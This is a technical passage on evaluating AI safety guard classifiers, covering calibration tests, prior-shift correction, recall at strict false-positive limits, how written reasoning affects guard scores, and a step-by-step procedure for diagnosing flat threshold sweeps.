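A calibrated guard could exceed the limit by chance. If each of the 200 flagged responses had a 10% chance of being safe, the expected number of safe ones would be 20, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2. The observed 40 is 4.7 standard deviations higher, and a count that high or higher would occur in about one in 60,000 samples. Scores above 0.9 would make such a count even less likely. The guard is therefore miscalibrated on these responses. At the usual 5% level, 28 safe responses would have been enough to reject calibration.

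The same percentage in a smaller sample is weak evidence of bad calibration. If the guard had flagged only ten responses and two were safe, the share would still be 20%, but a calibrated guard would do at least that badly by chance 26% of the time.

If only eight of the 200 flagged responses (4%) are safe, the test does not detect miscalibration, but the guard could still be miscalibrated. If it scored all 200 at 0.999, a calibrated guard would average only 0.2 safe responses, so eight would be far too many. If it scored them all at 0.9, the scores would be six percentage points too low, because 96% of the responses are unsafe. An evaluator who has the scores should therefore compare each group's average score directly with its unsafe share.

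The test assumes that the responses are independent and the labels are correct. Forty errors on rewordings of the same five requests would be much weaker evidence than forty unrelated errors. If the annotators' policy is stricter or looser than the guard's, some of the "errors" are disagreements about what counts as unsafe.

The result also puts a lower bound on the miscalibration. The flagged responses score at least 0.9 on average but only 80% are unsafe, so the gap between their average score and their unsafe rate is at least 10 points. They make up a fifth of the sample, so they contribute at least 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the ECE. Allowing for sampling error, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the gap is at least about 5 points, which would contribute 0.01.

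In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of calculation into a general measure, the Cutoff Calibration Error. For each range of scores, they multiply the share of items in the range by the gap between those items' average score and the fraction of them that are unsafe. The Cutoff Calibration Error is the largest of these products, and they prove that it never exceeds the ECE.

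Their ECE compares unsafe scores with unsafe frequencies. The version in the first section bins verdicts by confidence, so scores of 0.95 and 0.05 share a bin. Suppose the 200 flagged responses, 160 of which are unsafe, all score 0.95, and the other 800 all score 0.05 and are all safe. The guard is right on 96% of responses with 95% confidence, so the confidence-based ECE is 0.01. Binning by unsafe score separates the two groups and gives 0.07, because overconfidence on the flagged responses no longer cancels underconfidence on the rest.

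An evaluator can estimate the size of the error, not only its minimum, without seeing any scores. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) study a service that reveals only whether an item's hidden score reaches a threshold the evaluator picks. They check each item against one threshold and treat every score in a range as the range's midpoint. For the flagged responses above, the assumed average score is 0.95, which gives a gap of 15 points.

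With more data and narrower ranges, the estimate approaches the true error, as long as the unsafe share doesn't change too abruptly with the score. But by the upper bounds that Plaud and colleagues cite and prove, cutting the mean squared error by a factor of ten takes about 32 times as many items when the scores are visible and about 320 times as many when they are hidden.

### Flat sweeps from calibrated guards

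A perfectly calibrated guard can make the same errors across a wide range of thresholds. For example, on a test set of 500 unsafe and 500 safe prompts, a guard might give 0.99 to 495 of the unsafe prompts and five of the safe ones, and 0.01 to all the others. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 99% of the prompts scored 0.99 are unsafe and 1% of those scored 0.01 are. Every threshold from 0.02 to 0.99 would give the same ten errors.

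A guard that gives every prompt the same score can also be calibrated and have a flat sweep. If 30% of prompts are unsafe and every prompt scores 0.3, the guard flags nothing at any threshold from 0.4 to 0.9, and its scores can't rank the prompts. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) call a constant prediction like this a "climatological forecast", like predicting the same chance of rain every day.

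### Bad calibration without a flat sweep

A sweep's results can change a lot even when the scores are badly calibrated. Suppose a guard scores 200 prompts at each of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but prompts are unsafe only half as often as their scores imply. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.8 releases another 200 prompts at each step, yet the scores are too high by an average of 25 points. The limit on flagged items reveals this error even though the sweep isn't flat, because 55% of the prompts flagged at 0.9 are safe.

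The table compares these guards and adds one that gives the same five scores correctly.

| Guard's scores for 1,000 items | Decisions changed from 0.4 to 0.9 | Calibrated? | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or 0.01, with 1% errors in each group | 0 | yes | 0.99 |
| 0.3 for every item, with 30% unsafe | 0 | yes | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for 200 items (40 of them safe), 0.05 for 800 safe items | 0 | no | 0.98 |
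| Five levels, unsafe half as often as scored | 400 | no | 0.71 |
| Five levels, unsafe as often as scored | 400 | yes | 0.82 |

A flat sweep does not prove that a guard is badly calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated guard can have one too. A sweep that changes does not rule out bad calibration either.

WildGuard may be a real example of a badly calibrated classifier whose decisions would change in a threshold sweep. On a set of jailbreak prompts, Liu and colleagues measured an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 means at most 13.4% of the verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 points of the ECE must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. If both published figures are correct, more than a quarter of the prompts must have scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so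 a sweep over that range would have changed many decisions.

Gemma 3 27B's F1 stayed nearly constant in the sweep by Tasawong and colleagues, but that doesn't establish whether the model is badly calibrated. Gemma tends to flag safe items, so it may break the limit on flagged items. To find out, the evaluator would need to know whether more than a tenth of the items it flags at a threshold of 0.9 are safe.

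### When unsafe items are rare

As the example with the cost formula showed, a guard calibrated on a balanced test set can be miscalibrated where unsafe items are rare. Bayes' rule gives the general correction. If π is the share of items that are unsafe, the log-odds that an item with a given score is unsafe are:

ln(P(score | unsafe) / P(score | safe)) + ln(π / (1 − π))

The first term compares how often unsafe and safe items get that score. It stays the same if each class looks the same in both settings, so that only the proportions differ. Moving from an unsafe share of π₀ to one of π₁ then adds the same amount to the log-odds of every item:

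shift = ln(π₁ / (1 − π₁)) − ln(π₀ / (1 − π₀))

On a balanced test set, the log-odds of the base rate are zero. If 1% of real traffic is unsafe, they fall to ln(1/99), or −4.6. A score of 0.99 has log-odds of ln(99), or 4.6, so the two cancel. If the classifier was calibrated on the test set, an item it scores 0.99 has only a 50% chance of being unsafe in this traffic.

The guard that scored everything 0.99 or 0.01 shows this effect. Among 10,000 real prompts, 100 are unsafe, and the guard flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 safe prompts, which is another 99. Recall, the false-positive rate and the flat sweep are unchanged, but half of the flagged prompts are now safe, far above the 1% limit at a threshold of 0.99.

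Correcting the scores changes 0.99 to 0.5 and 0.01 to about 0.0001. The guard still flags the same 198 prompts at a threshold of 0.4, but it now flags none at 0.6. The sweep from 0.4 to 0.9 is no longer flat, even though the ranking hasn't changed.

This correction is standard. Elkan proves a version of it, and so do Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) calls the underlying change prior shift or label shift.

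Saerens and colleagues' method estimates an unknown new share of unsafe items from unlabelled data. It starts with the share in the training data, corrects every score for that share, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test items, the method estimated its share at 14.7%. Accuracy was 90.1% without a correction, 93.6% with the estimated share, and 94.0% with the true share.

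The correction requires calibrated scores, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident. Suppose a guard's log-odds are three times too large. An item that should score 0.99 on the balanced test set then has log-odds of 13.8 instead of 4.6. The correction subtracts 4.6, which leaves 9.2 and gives a score of 0.9999 instead of the correct 0.5. If rounding has made the score exactly 1, its log-odds are infinite and the correction has no effect.

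The assumption that each class looks the same may also fail. Flores and colleagues consider it reasonable in many clinical settings, where a disease produces similar signs in different populations but is more common in some. It's less reasonable for guards. The filter Jev, for instance, gave AdvBench's harmful prompts higher scores on average than XSTest's unsafe ones. Benchmarks also often contain safe prompts chosen to look dangerous. If safe prompts in real traffic are easier to recognise, fewer of them will score high, and the correction will lower the scores too much.

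Prevalence also affects whether a guard is worth running at its default threshold. Hu compares moderators by expected loss, which is the safe share of traffic times the false-alarm rate, plus the unsafe share times the miss rate times a weight for misses. With 1% unsafe items and equal weights, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest loss of the compared models, at about 0.10 per item. Allowing everything, which Hu's comparison leaves out, would have a loss of only 0.01. In this setting, OLMo at its default threshold of 0.5 is therefore worse than no guard, despite its low ECE.

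### What a low ECE leaves out

Statisticians separate calibration from a second property called refinement. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) traces the idea to Murphy's work on the Brier score in 1972. DeGroot and Fienberg extended it in the early 1980s to all proper scoring rules, which are measures that give the best expected result to someone who reports their true probabilities. For the Brier score, the split is:

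Brier score = Σ w × (s − f)² + Σ w × f × (1 − f)

The sums run over the distinct scores s, where w is the share of items with score s and f is the share of those items that are unsafe. The first sum measures calibration error. The second is the refinement loss, which is large when items with the same score are a mix of safe and unsafe.

The guard that scored 200 responses at 0.95 and 800 at 0.05 has a calibration error of 0.0065 and a refinement loss of 0.032, for a total of 0.0385. In that sample 16% of responses are unsafe, so a guard that scored everything 0.16 would have no calibration error, but it would be much less useful, with a refinement loss of 0.134.

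*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) breaks refinement loss down further, as the uncertainty in the labels minus sharpness, which measures how far the scores separate items into groups with different unsafe shares. The label uncertainty here is 0.134. The constant score and the miscalibrated guard differ in refinement loss because the constant score has a sharpness of zero and the guard has a sharpness of 0.102.

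An evaluator could make the miscalibrated guard perfectly calibrated by replacing 0.95 with 0.8 and 0.05 with 0. The refinement loss would stay at 0.032, and the sweep would still be flat for every threshold above 0 and up to 0.8. The change also wouldn't restore any distinctions the guard had once made between degrees of risk among the 200 flagged responses. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the general point that calibration checks alone can't detect information lost when a model reduces an item to a score.

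Averaging within bins can also make the ECE look better than it is. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, three-quarters of items are unsafe, and a guard gives every unsafe item 0.749 and every safe item 0.751. Rounded to two decimals, every score is 0.75, which looks perfectly calibrated. The ECE is almost zero with bins a tenth wide, but 0.376 with a separate bin for each of the two original scores. A threshold of 0.75 flags every safe item and no unsafe ones.

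Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that binning scores can only lower the measured calibration error or leave it unchanged. In their ImageNet test, the measured error of a recalibrated image classifier was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

A low average can hide a few very confident mistakes, so Lek and colleagues also measure the share of items that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Each is an unsafe item scored below 0.1 or a safe one scored above 0.9, so no threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 can correct it. The large Qwen3Guard model ranked items very well but had a noticeably higher rate of these errors than LLaDA-Guard, the team's own model.

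A threshold can work well even if the guard is poorly calibrated elsewhere. Flores and colleagues point out that, for a threshold c, it may be enough that more than a fraction c of the items scoring above c are unsafe, and less than a fraction c of those scoring below it are. This condition uses only each group's overall unsafe rate, so a different threshold might do better, but when it holds, the guard's current decisions beat flagging everything or nothing.

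The guard flags 200 of the 1,000 responses. Of those, 80% are unsafe, and none of the other responses are. The decisions therefore pass this check at any threshold from 0.1 up to 0.8, even though the scores fail the calibration test. The decisions fail the check at thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9, where the guard still flags 200 responses although a developer should flag none.

At a threshold of 0.9, a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flagging the 200 responses gives a weighted loss of 40 × 0.9 = 36, while allowing them gives 160 × 0.1 = 16. The difference is 20 per 1,000 responses, or 0.02 per response, which equals the minimum contribution to the ECE calculated earlier. Rossellini and colleagues prove that a threshold's excess loss, compared with the best rule that preserves the order of the items, is at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error. *Testable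 and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) shows that this guarantee doesn't extend in the same form to rules that reverse the order, but changing the threshold never reverses it.

Most guard developers consider a miss at least as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of 0.5 or lower. For anyone who considers a miss one to nine times as bad, the threshold lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the miscalibration in this example wouldn't make any decision worse.

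## What do clustered scores cost when few false alarms are allowed?

Badly calibrated scores may do no harm at a threshold between 0.1 and 0.5, but many deployed filters need a higher one. They have to let nearly every safe message through, which often takes a threshold close to 1, where an overconfident guard model's scores are most tightly clustered.

### Why the limit is so low

Most messages are harmless, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a guard checks a million prompts a day, 1% of them are unsafe, and it catches 80% of those. It then catches 8,000 unsafe prompts a day, and each percentage point of false-positive rate adds 9,900 false alarms.

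| False-positive rate | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 99,000 | 7% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |

The same guard would reach 89% precision with a false-positive rate of 10% on a test set that is half unsafe, but it needs a rate of 0.1% to reach that precision in this traffic.

*SITO* (2026) evaluates a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian). It calculates precision for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful, using the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for recall and the upper end for the false-positive rate. Even if a guard raises no false alarms on 500 safe prompts, the upper end of the interval for its false-positive rate is 0.76%. At that rate, with 80% recall and 1% harmful traffic, almost half of the guard's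 flags could be wrong.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) warn that a filter that flags 10% of harmless queries could drive users away, and say the tolerable rate for deployed classifiers is often below 1%. Chu and colleagues report from their own deployment that false alarms can substantially worsen the service for users and raise maintenance costs. Neither paper quantifies the damage. A higher false-alarm rate is tolerable if the filter sends flagged messages to a second check instead of blocking them.

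### When ties use up the budget

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the highest recall that any threshold achieves without exceeding that rate. With 500 safe prompts and a limit of 1%, the guard may flag at most five of them. The threshold therefore has to be above the sixth-highest safe score, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that score above that score.

Suppose 12 of the safe prompts and 400 of 500 unsafe prompts score exactly 1.0. A threshold of 1.0 flags those 12 safe prompts, for a false positive rate of 2.4%, and any higher threshold flags nothing. Recall at a 1% false positive rate is therefore zero, although the guard catches 80% of unsafe prompts at 2.4%.

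A program that draws a straight line between those two operating points would report 33% recall at the 1% limit. The guard could reach that recall only by flagging a random five-twelfths of the tied prompts, so it might block a request one day and allow the same request the next.

Ties also make the measured recall depend heavily on which safe prompts happen to be sampled. If 1% of all safe prompts would score exactly 1.0, a random sample of 500 contains five or fewer of them about 62% of the time. An evaluator would measure the same guard's recall as at least 80% with one of those samples and as zero with any other.

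### Lost resolution and lost ranking

How well the guard in this example performs at a 1% false-alarm limit depends on how the tied inputs would rank if their scores were more precise. Suppose the ties came from rounding, and the evaluator goes back to the logit gaps behind the scores.

The 12 safe prompts might have gaps between 6.5 and 8, while 350 of the unsafe prompts have gaps above 8. A threshold at a gap of 8, which is a score of about 0.9997, would then catch 70% of unsafe prompts with no false alarms. In that case, the guard ranked the prompts well, but saturation made the ranking hard to use. If the evaluator had saved the scores at full precision, a finer threshold would have been enough to use it.

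Alternatively, the sixth-highest gap among the safe prompts might be 12, with only 40 unsafe prompts above it. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is then 8%. Neither a finer threshold nor temperature scaling, or any other adjustment that keeps the prompts in the same order, would help, because the errors rank above most of the correct detections.

A low recall at 1% doesn't distinguish these two guards unless the evaluator knows how finely the scores were stored.

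### The same models with and without reasoning

The best evidence on how much clustering hurts the performance of real classifiers comes from work Chegini and colleagues did at Apple. They ran models with and without written reasoning before the verdict, and measured recall at strict false-positive limits. The two tasks were classifying text as safe or unsafe and detecting hallucinations, meaning answers that the supplied source text doesn't support.

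For the safety task, they tested five general-purpose models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families and three models built for reasoning: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a guard on about 128,000 examples that included written reasoning. They turned reasoning off in the reasoning models by putting an empty reasoning section at the start of the answer.

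Four of the nine test sets contained prompts (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, AegisSafetyTest and the prompt half of WildGuardTest), and the other five contained chatbot responses (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and the response half of WildGuardTest). The score was the probability of "Unsafe" relative to "Safe" when the model gave its label. With reasoning on, the model finished its reasoning before giving the label.

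| Model | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, off | Recall at 1%, reasoning on | Recall at 1%, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8% | 54.5% | 3.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 21.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
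| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy for seven of the nine models but lowered average recall at a 1% false-positive rate for all nine. The loss was largest for K2-Think, QwQ-32B and the fine-tuned guard. It was smaller when more false positives were allowed. At a 5% false-positive rate, the fine-tuned guard caught 46.0% of unsafe items with reasoning and 62.6% without.

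These recalls are averages over the test sets, and each set's threshold was chosen using that set's own labels. A deployed guard would have to use one threshold for all its traffic, so its recall would probably be lower in both modes. The averages also hide exceptions, such as AegisSafetyTest, where K2-Think caught more unsafe prompts with reasoning (40.9%) than without (28.4%).

The result doesn't seem to depend on how the model capitalizes its labels. In the peer-reviewed version of *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B with labels in all capitals and all lower case. On ToxicChat, recall at a 1% false alarm rate was 37% to 41% with reasoning and 50% to 54% without.

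### How accuracy and recall can move in opposite directions

Accuracy in this study is the share of correct verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, so it depends on where 0.5 falls among the guard's scores. On OpenAI Moderation, the fine-tuned guard's accuracy was 81.4% with reasoning and 66.6% without, but the area under its ROC curve was higher without reasoning, at 0.950 compared with 0.921. The guard ranked the prompts better without reasoning, and 0.5 was probably a poor threshold for the scores it gave that way. Choosing a better threshold could therefore provide at least some of the accuracy that reasoning appears to add.

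Reasoning can also remove many false alarms but leave the highest-scoring ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary Llama-3-8B flagged 1,095 safe items without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of those and flagged 63 new ones, leaving 453. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate still fell slightly. Recall at that limit depends on how high the remaining false alarms score, because a small number of high-scoring ones can use up all that the limit allows.

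### How confidence in a wrong verdict grows

To find out where the extreme scores came from, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the probability of "Unsafe" at that point. One safe prompt was a request for a script for a 60-second video about making money with AI tools. The probability began at 9% and fell to zero during the part of the reasoning about a creative project. It then climbed unevenly during the part about missing context and people vulnerable to scams, and ended at 99%.

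When the same measurement was averaged over many safe items that the models ended up flagging, the probability again rose towards certainty. Choosing only false alarms guarantees that the curves end above 0.5, so the rise is partly a product of the selection. But it doesn't guarantee that they end near 1, and the full set of scores shows the same pattern. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned guard's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when it was wrong. Without reasoning, many more were between 0.3 and 0.7.

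*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found no such growth. Na trained a simple linear classifier to predict the verdict from a reasoning guard's internal activations, and the classifier's average confidence was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end. Both findings can be true because Na's classifier didn't measure the probability of the label itself, and Chegini and colleagues averaged only over mistakes.

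Na also found that rerunning the reasoning and taking a majority vote changed only about 5% of verdicts. Changes that rare hardly affect accuracy, but if one safe prompt in a hundred gets a confident wrong verdict because the reasoning happened to go wrong, those prompts alone use up a 1% false-alarm limit.

### Which loss did reasoning cause?

Chegini and colleagues attribute the drop in recall to extreme confidence. But making scores more extreme doesn't by itself change the ranking, so the drop must come from items changing order or becoming tied.

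For QwQ-32B, the evidence suggests that the missed detections come from how the scores rank items rather than from clustering. Chegini and colleagues plotted the scores as log-odds on an axis from −20 to 20, well beyond the 6.2 at which bfloat16 probabilities round to 1. With reasoning, safe items had a longer tail of very high scores. This tail raises the threshold needed to keep false alarms at 1%, so the guard misses unsafe items it would otherwise have caught, and a finer threshold can't recover them. The paper explains that more safe items exceeded the threshold because of the tail, but by definition about 1% exceed it in either mode.

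In the published XSTest results, the fine-tuned guard with reasoning flagged 97.4% of unsafe responses and 17.9% of safe ones at a threshold of 0.5, and the area under the curve was 0.894. A flagged unsafe response always scores higher than an unflagged safe one, and such pairs contribute 0.80 to the area. Nearly all the rest comes from pairs in which the guard flagged both responses. For the total to be 0.894, the unsafe response must have had the higher score in only 42% to 54% of those pairs.

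So among the responses it flagged, the guard's score separated unsafe from safe responses about as well as chance. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate allowed, it caught only 2.6% of unsafe responses, compared with 89.7% when it didn't reason. The calculation counts a tie as half right, so a scrambled order and a large block of ties could give the same result. A finer threshold on the same scores wouldn't help in either case, but more precise scores might break the ties.

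Average area under the curve across all nine test sets fell with reasoning for seven of the nine models, which is further evidence that the ranking got worse. The differences were small. For the fine-tuned guard, the average was 0.884 without reasoning and 0.855 with it. A small drop in area is compatible with a large loss of recall at a 1% false positive rate, because the part of the curve below that rate can contribute at most 0.01 to the area.

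### Confidence that the model states itself

Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to write a confidence from 0 to 100 next to its label. Each verdict therefore had two scores, the label's probability and the stated confidence. The table gives average recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

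The label-probability figures don't match those for QwQ-32B in the earlier table because the prompts differed. Asking for a confidence roughly doubled recall with reasoning, from 8.1% to 16.8%, so exactly how much reasoning lowers recall depends on the prompt's wording.

Without reasoning, stated confidence had zero recall on five of the nine test sets when false alarms were limited to 1% of safe items. On XSTest, one of those five, the label probability caught 94.9% of unsafe responses. Over whole test sets, the two scores ranked items similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. Chegini and colleagues attribute the failures to the coarse steps of stated confidence, which prevent fine adjustment of the threshold. If the model gives its top confidence to more than 1% of safe items, any threshold that flags something exceeds the limit.

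Clustered scores lose recall at low false-alarm rates mostly because they are too coarse. The stated numbers gave tied scores to examples that the label probabilities ranked, so an evaluator with access to the probabilities could recover much of the recall. Reasoning improved the results for stated confidence, but label probabilities still did better, with or without reasoning.

### Where reasoning helped

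The clearest exception was CovidQA, a hallucination test set of questions about COVID-19. At a 1% false-positive rate, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. K2-Think and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 also did much better with reasoning.

With reasoning, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers at a threshold of 0.5, so meeting the 1% limit meant removing fewer than two-thirds of its false alarms. On HarmBench's responses, it flagged 20.1% of safe items. Meeting the limit there meant removing 95% of its false alarms, and recall fell to 1.5%. Clustered scores do little harm when a guard makes few enough false alarms at 0.5, because it hardly needs to distinguish among the items it flags.

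Reasoning doesn't always improve hallucination detection. On CovidQA, Lynx-8B, a model trained to detect hallucinations, scored 57.4% with reasoning and 68.8% without it. Averaged over all six hallucination test sets, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false alarm rate was also lower with reasoning, at 39.2% compared with 51.8%.

### ResponseGuard

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, also by Na, compares ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images that gives a score without reasoning, with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which reasons first. They were about equally good at detecting harmful responses, with F1 scores of 77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for GuardReasoner-VL-3B. But with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, GuardReasoner-VL-3B kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

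These figures can't be used to compare the two guards at the strict limit, because Na reports no recall at 1% for ResponseGuard and no ECE for the reasoning guard, and the two are built on different models. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee good recall at 1%. When Na used ResponseGuard to check answers sentence by sentence as a chatbot wrote them, a threshold of 0.5 stopped 95.0% of harmful answers but interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

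The reasoning guard kept a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which is puzzling if its scores were tied. If nearly every flagged item scored exactly 1, the guard should keep either almost all of its recall or none. Perhaps the scores were only very close to 1 and still had some order, or the program interpolated linearly across the ties. With interpolation, a guard that flags 10% of safe items at a threshold of 0.5 would appear to keep exactly a tenth of its recall at 1%. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which happened, so the result shows severe saturation but not whether the underlying ranking was bad.

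*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* compares text-only guards at a 1% false-positive rate. LeanGuard, a small classifier that gives only a label, caught 44.8% of harmful items, while a larger reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na argues that the gap must come from how the guards rank items, because rescaling scores can't change recall at a fixed false-positive rate. This is true when rescaling keeps different scores different, but rounding can make them equal. Na's argument therefore rules out a simple calibration problem but doesn't show how much smaller the gap would be if scores were stored more precisely.

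Differences in architecture and pretraining may also contribute to the gap between LeanGuard and the reasoning guard. Na trained the same Llama-3.2-1B model with and without reasoning and got almost identical F1 scores, 81.35 and 81.42, but doesn't report recall at 1% for that pair. The same-model tests by Chegini and colleagues therefore remain the better evidence that reasoning itself lowers recall when few false alarms are allowed.

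## How can an evaluator find the cause?

Identical results at every threshold have many possible explanations, from a programming mistake to an easy test set. The procedure below starts with the checks that take the least work. Six of its eight steps need only the scores and labels from the original run. Step 6 may require running the guard again, and step 7 needs new items and people to label them.

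```
# score, label: one per item (label is unsafe or safe)
# flagged(t): the items that the real system flags at threshold t
# low, high: the ends of the sweep, such as 0.3 and 0.7

1. check that flagged(-1) contains every item
   check that flagged(2) contains no item

2. print the number of distinct scores
   print the largest tie, with its unsafe and safe counts

3. inside = items with low <= score < high
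   check that exactly these items leave the flagged set
     between low and high
   for neighbouring thresholds t < u:
     print how many items are in flagged(t) but not flagged(u)

4. plot ln(score / (1 - score)) for unsafe and safe items

5. for t in the distinct scores, plus one value above them all:
     print t, unsafe items flagged, safe items flagged

6. if step 2 found large ties:
     score = logit(unsafe) - logit(safe), unrounded
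     repeat steps 2 to 5

7. if few or no items are inside the range:
     add borderline items, labelled without the guard
     repeat steps 3 to 5

8. compare the safe share of flagged items with 1 - high
   compare the unsafe share of the other items with low
```

The function flagged(t) should call the code that makes the real decisions, because a copy written for the test can work correctly even when the original is broken.

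### Step 1: impossible thresholds

All scores lie between 0 and 1, so a threshold of −1 should flag everything and a threshold of 2 should flag nothing. If both give the same decisions, the threshold isn't affecting them. Thresholds of exactly 0 and 1 make a worse test, because items can score exactly 0 or 1, and programs differ in whether they flag a score equal to the threshold.

If only a few items stay unflagged at a threshold of −1, they may have no scores. In most programming languages, any comparison with a missing number is false, so the program lets those items through at every threshold. Or they may be failing a second test, since some guards require two high scores to flag an item.

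If an item is still flagged at a threshold of 2, some other rule is blocking it. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested a small IBM toxicity classifier as a filter on biology assistants in 2,248 cases. In about 500 of them, the assistant had already refused, so the classifier never scored an answer. On the two routes that used Anthropic's models, these refusals alone made a 20% budget impossible to meet at any classifier threshold.

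Passing both tests rules out a disconnected threshold but few other causes. For example, a program that rounds every score to 0 or 1 before comparing it with the threshold would also pass.

### Step 2: distinct scores and ties

A sweep can find at most k + 1 operating points for a guard with k distinct scores. Two distinct scores among a thousand items almost certainly mean hard labels. Around ten suggest a rating scale or a vote. Hundreds of distinct scores with one big tie at exactly 1 suggest rounding. If nearly all the scores are different, coarse scores aren't the problem.

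The evaluator should also check which items share the most common score. If they are all unsafe, the tie does no harm, but a few safe items among them can use up a strict false-alarm limit.

An evaluator can sometimes infer a tie from published results. Xiao set a threshold for DonkeyRail, the text-overlap classifier, just above the fourth-highest of 192 scores for legitimate replies. This allows up to three false alarms on those replies, but there were none, so the four highest scores must have been identical. A tie is plausible because half of the replies came from tasks that asked the agent to quote or reuse a record, and exact copies all get nearly the maximum overlap.

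### Step 3: scores inside the range

The number of scores inside the range should equal the number of decisions that change between its ends. Comparing the items themselves is safer than comparing totals. If the range contains scores but no decision changes, the program is using something other than the saved scores, perhaps a rounded version of them. If the range contains no scores and no decision changes, the sweep is flat because the range is empty, and the remaining question is why it is empty.

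The flat stretch extends to the nearest score on each side. In the sharpened version of the ten prompts, those scores are 0.026 and 0.88, so every threshold above 0.026 and up to 0.88 gives the same decisions. Reporting this range is more informative than reporting only that 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give the same decisions.

Scores can also be missing because nobody collected them. *Privacy Washing* (2026) describes a system that searches companies' privacy policies for contradictions. A model scores pairs of statements, and a panel of judges decides which flagged pairs are contradictions. Raising the model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removed three of 32 confirmed contradictions in one collection of policies and three of 79 in the other. Lowering it below 0.5 could not change these counts, because the judges had never seen a pair that scored below 0.5.

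A guard's logs have the same gap if they contain only the messages it flagged. Every threshold below the old one then appears to give the same result. The evaluator can catch this by comparing the number of saved scores with the number of requests.

### Step 4: a plot on the log-odds scale

An ordinary histogram of saturated scores shows two tall bars, one at each end. Plotting the same scores as log-odds spreads them out and shows how they are distributed within each bar. Scores of exactly 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so they need separate bars. Some programs instead replace them with values like 0.000001 and 0.999999, which creates false spikes at -13.8 and 13.8.

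Unsafe and safe items should have different colours. If the scores form two distant groups, each nearly all one colour, the guard separates this test set well. If both groups contain a mix of colours, many of the guard's errors are confident. A sharp vertical edge suggests that something cut the data off, as happened with the unjudged pairs.

The plot also shows whether the scale is reversed. In *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a study of how guards react to rewording, a high score means that a response is safe. If an evaluator applied the usual "flag if at or above" rule to those scores, the sweep would still pass step 1, because the lowest and highest thresholds would flag everything and nothing. But the plot would show the safe items at the high end, where the unsafe items should be under that rule.

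In a third pattern, the scores form a single group on one side of the sweep range. In the brain-scan experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, the highest score in any noise-removal condition was 0.189 (−1.5 in log-odds). The median score for damaged slices ranged from 0.001 to 0.000014 (−6.9 to −11.2), depending on the noise. All of these scores are below 0.3, so a sweep from 0.3 to 0.7 could not have changed how any of them were classified.

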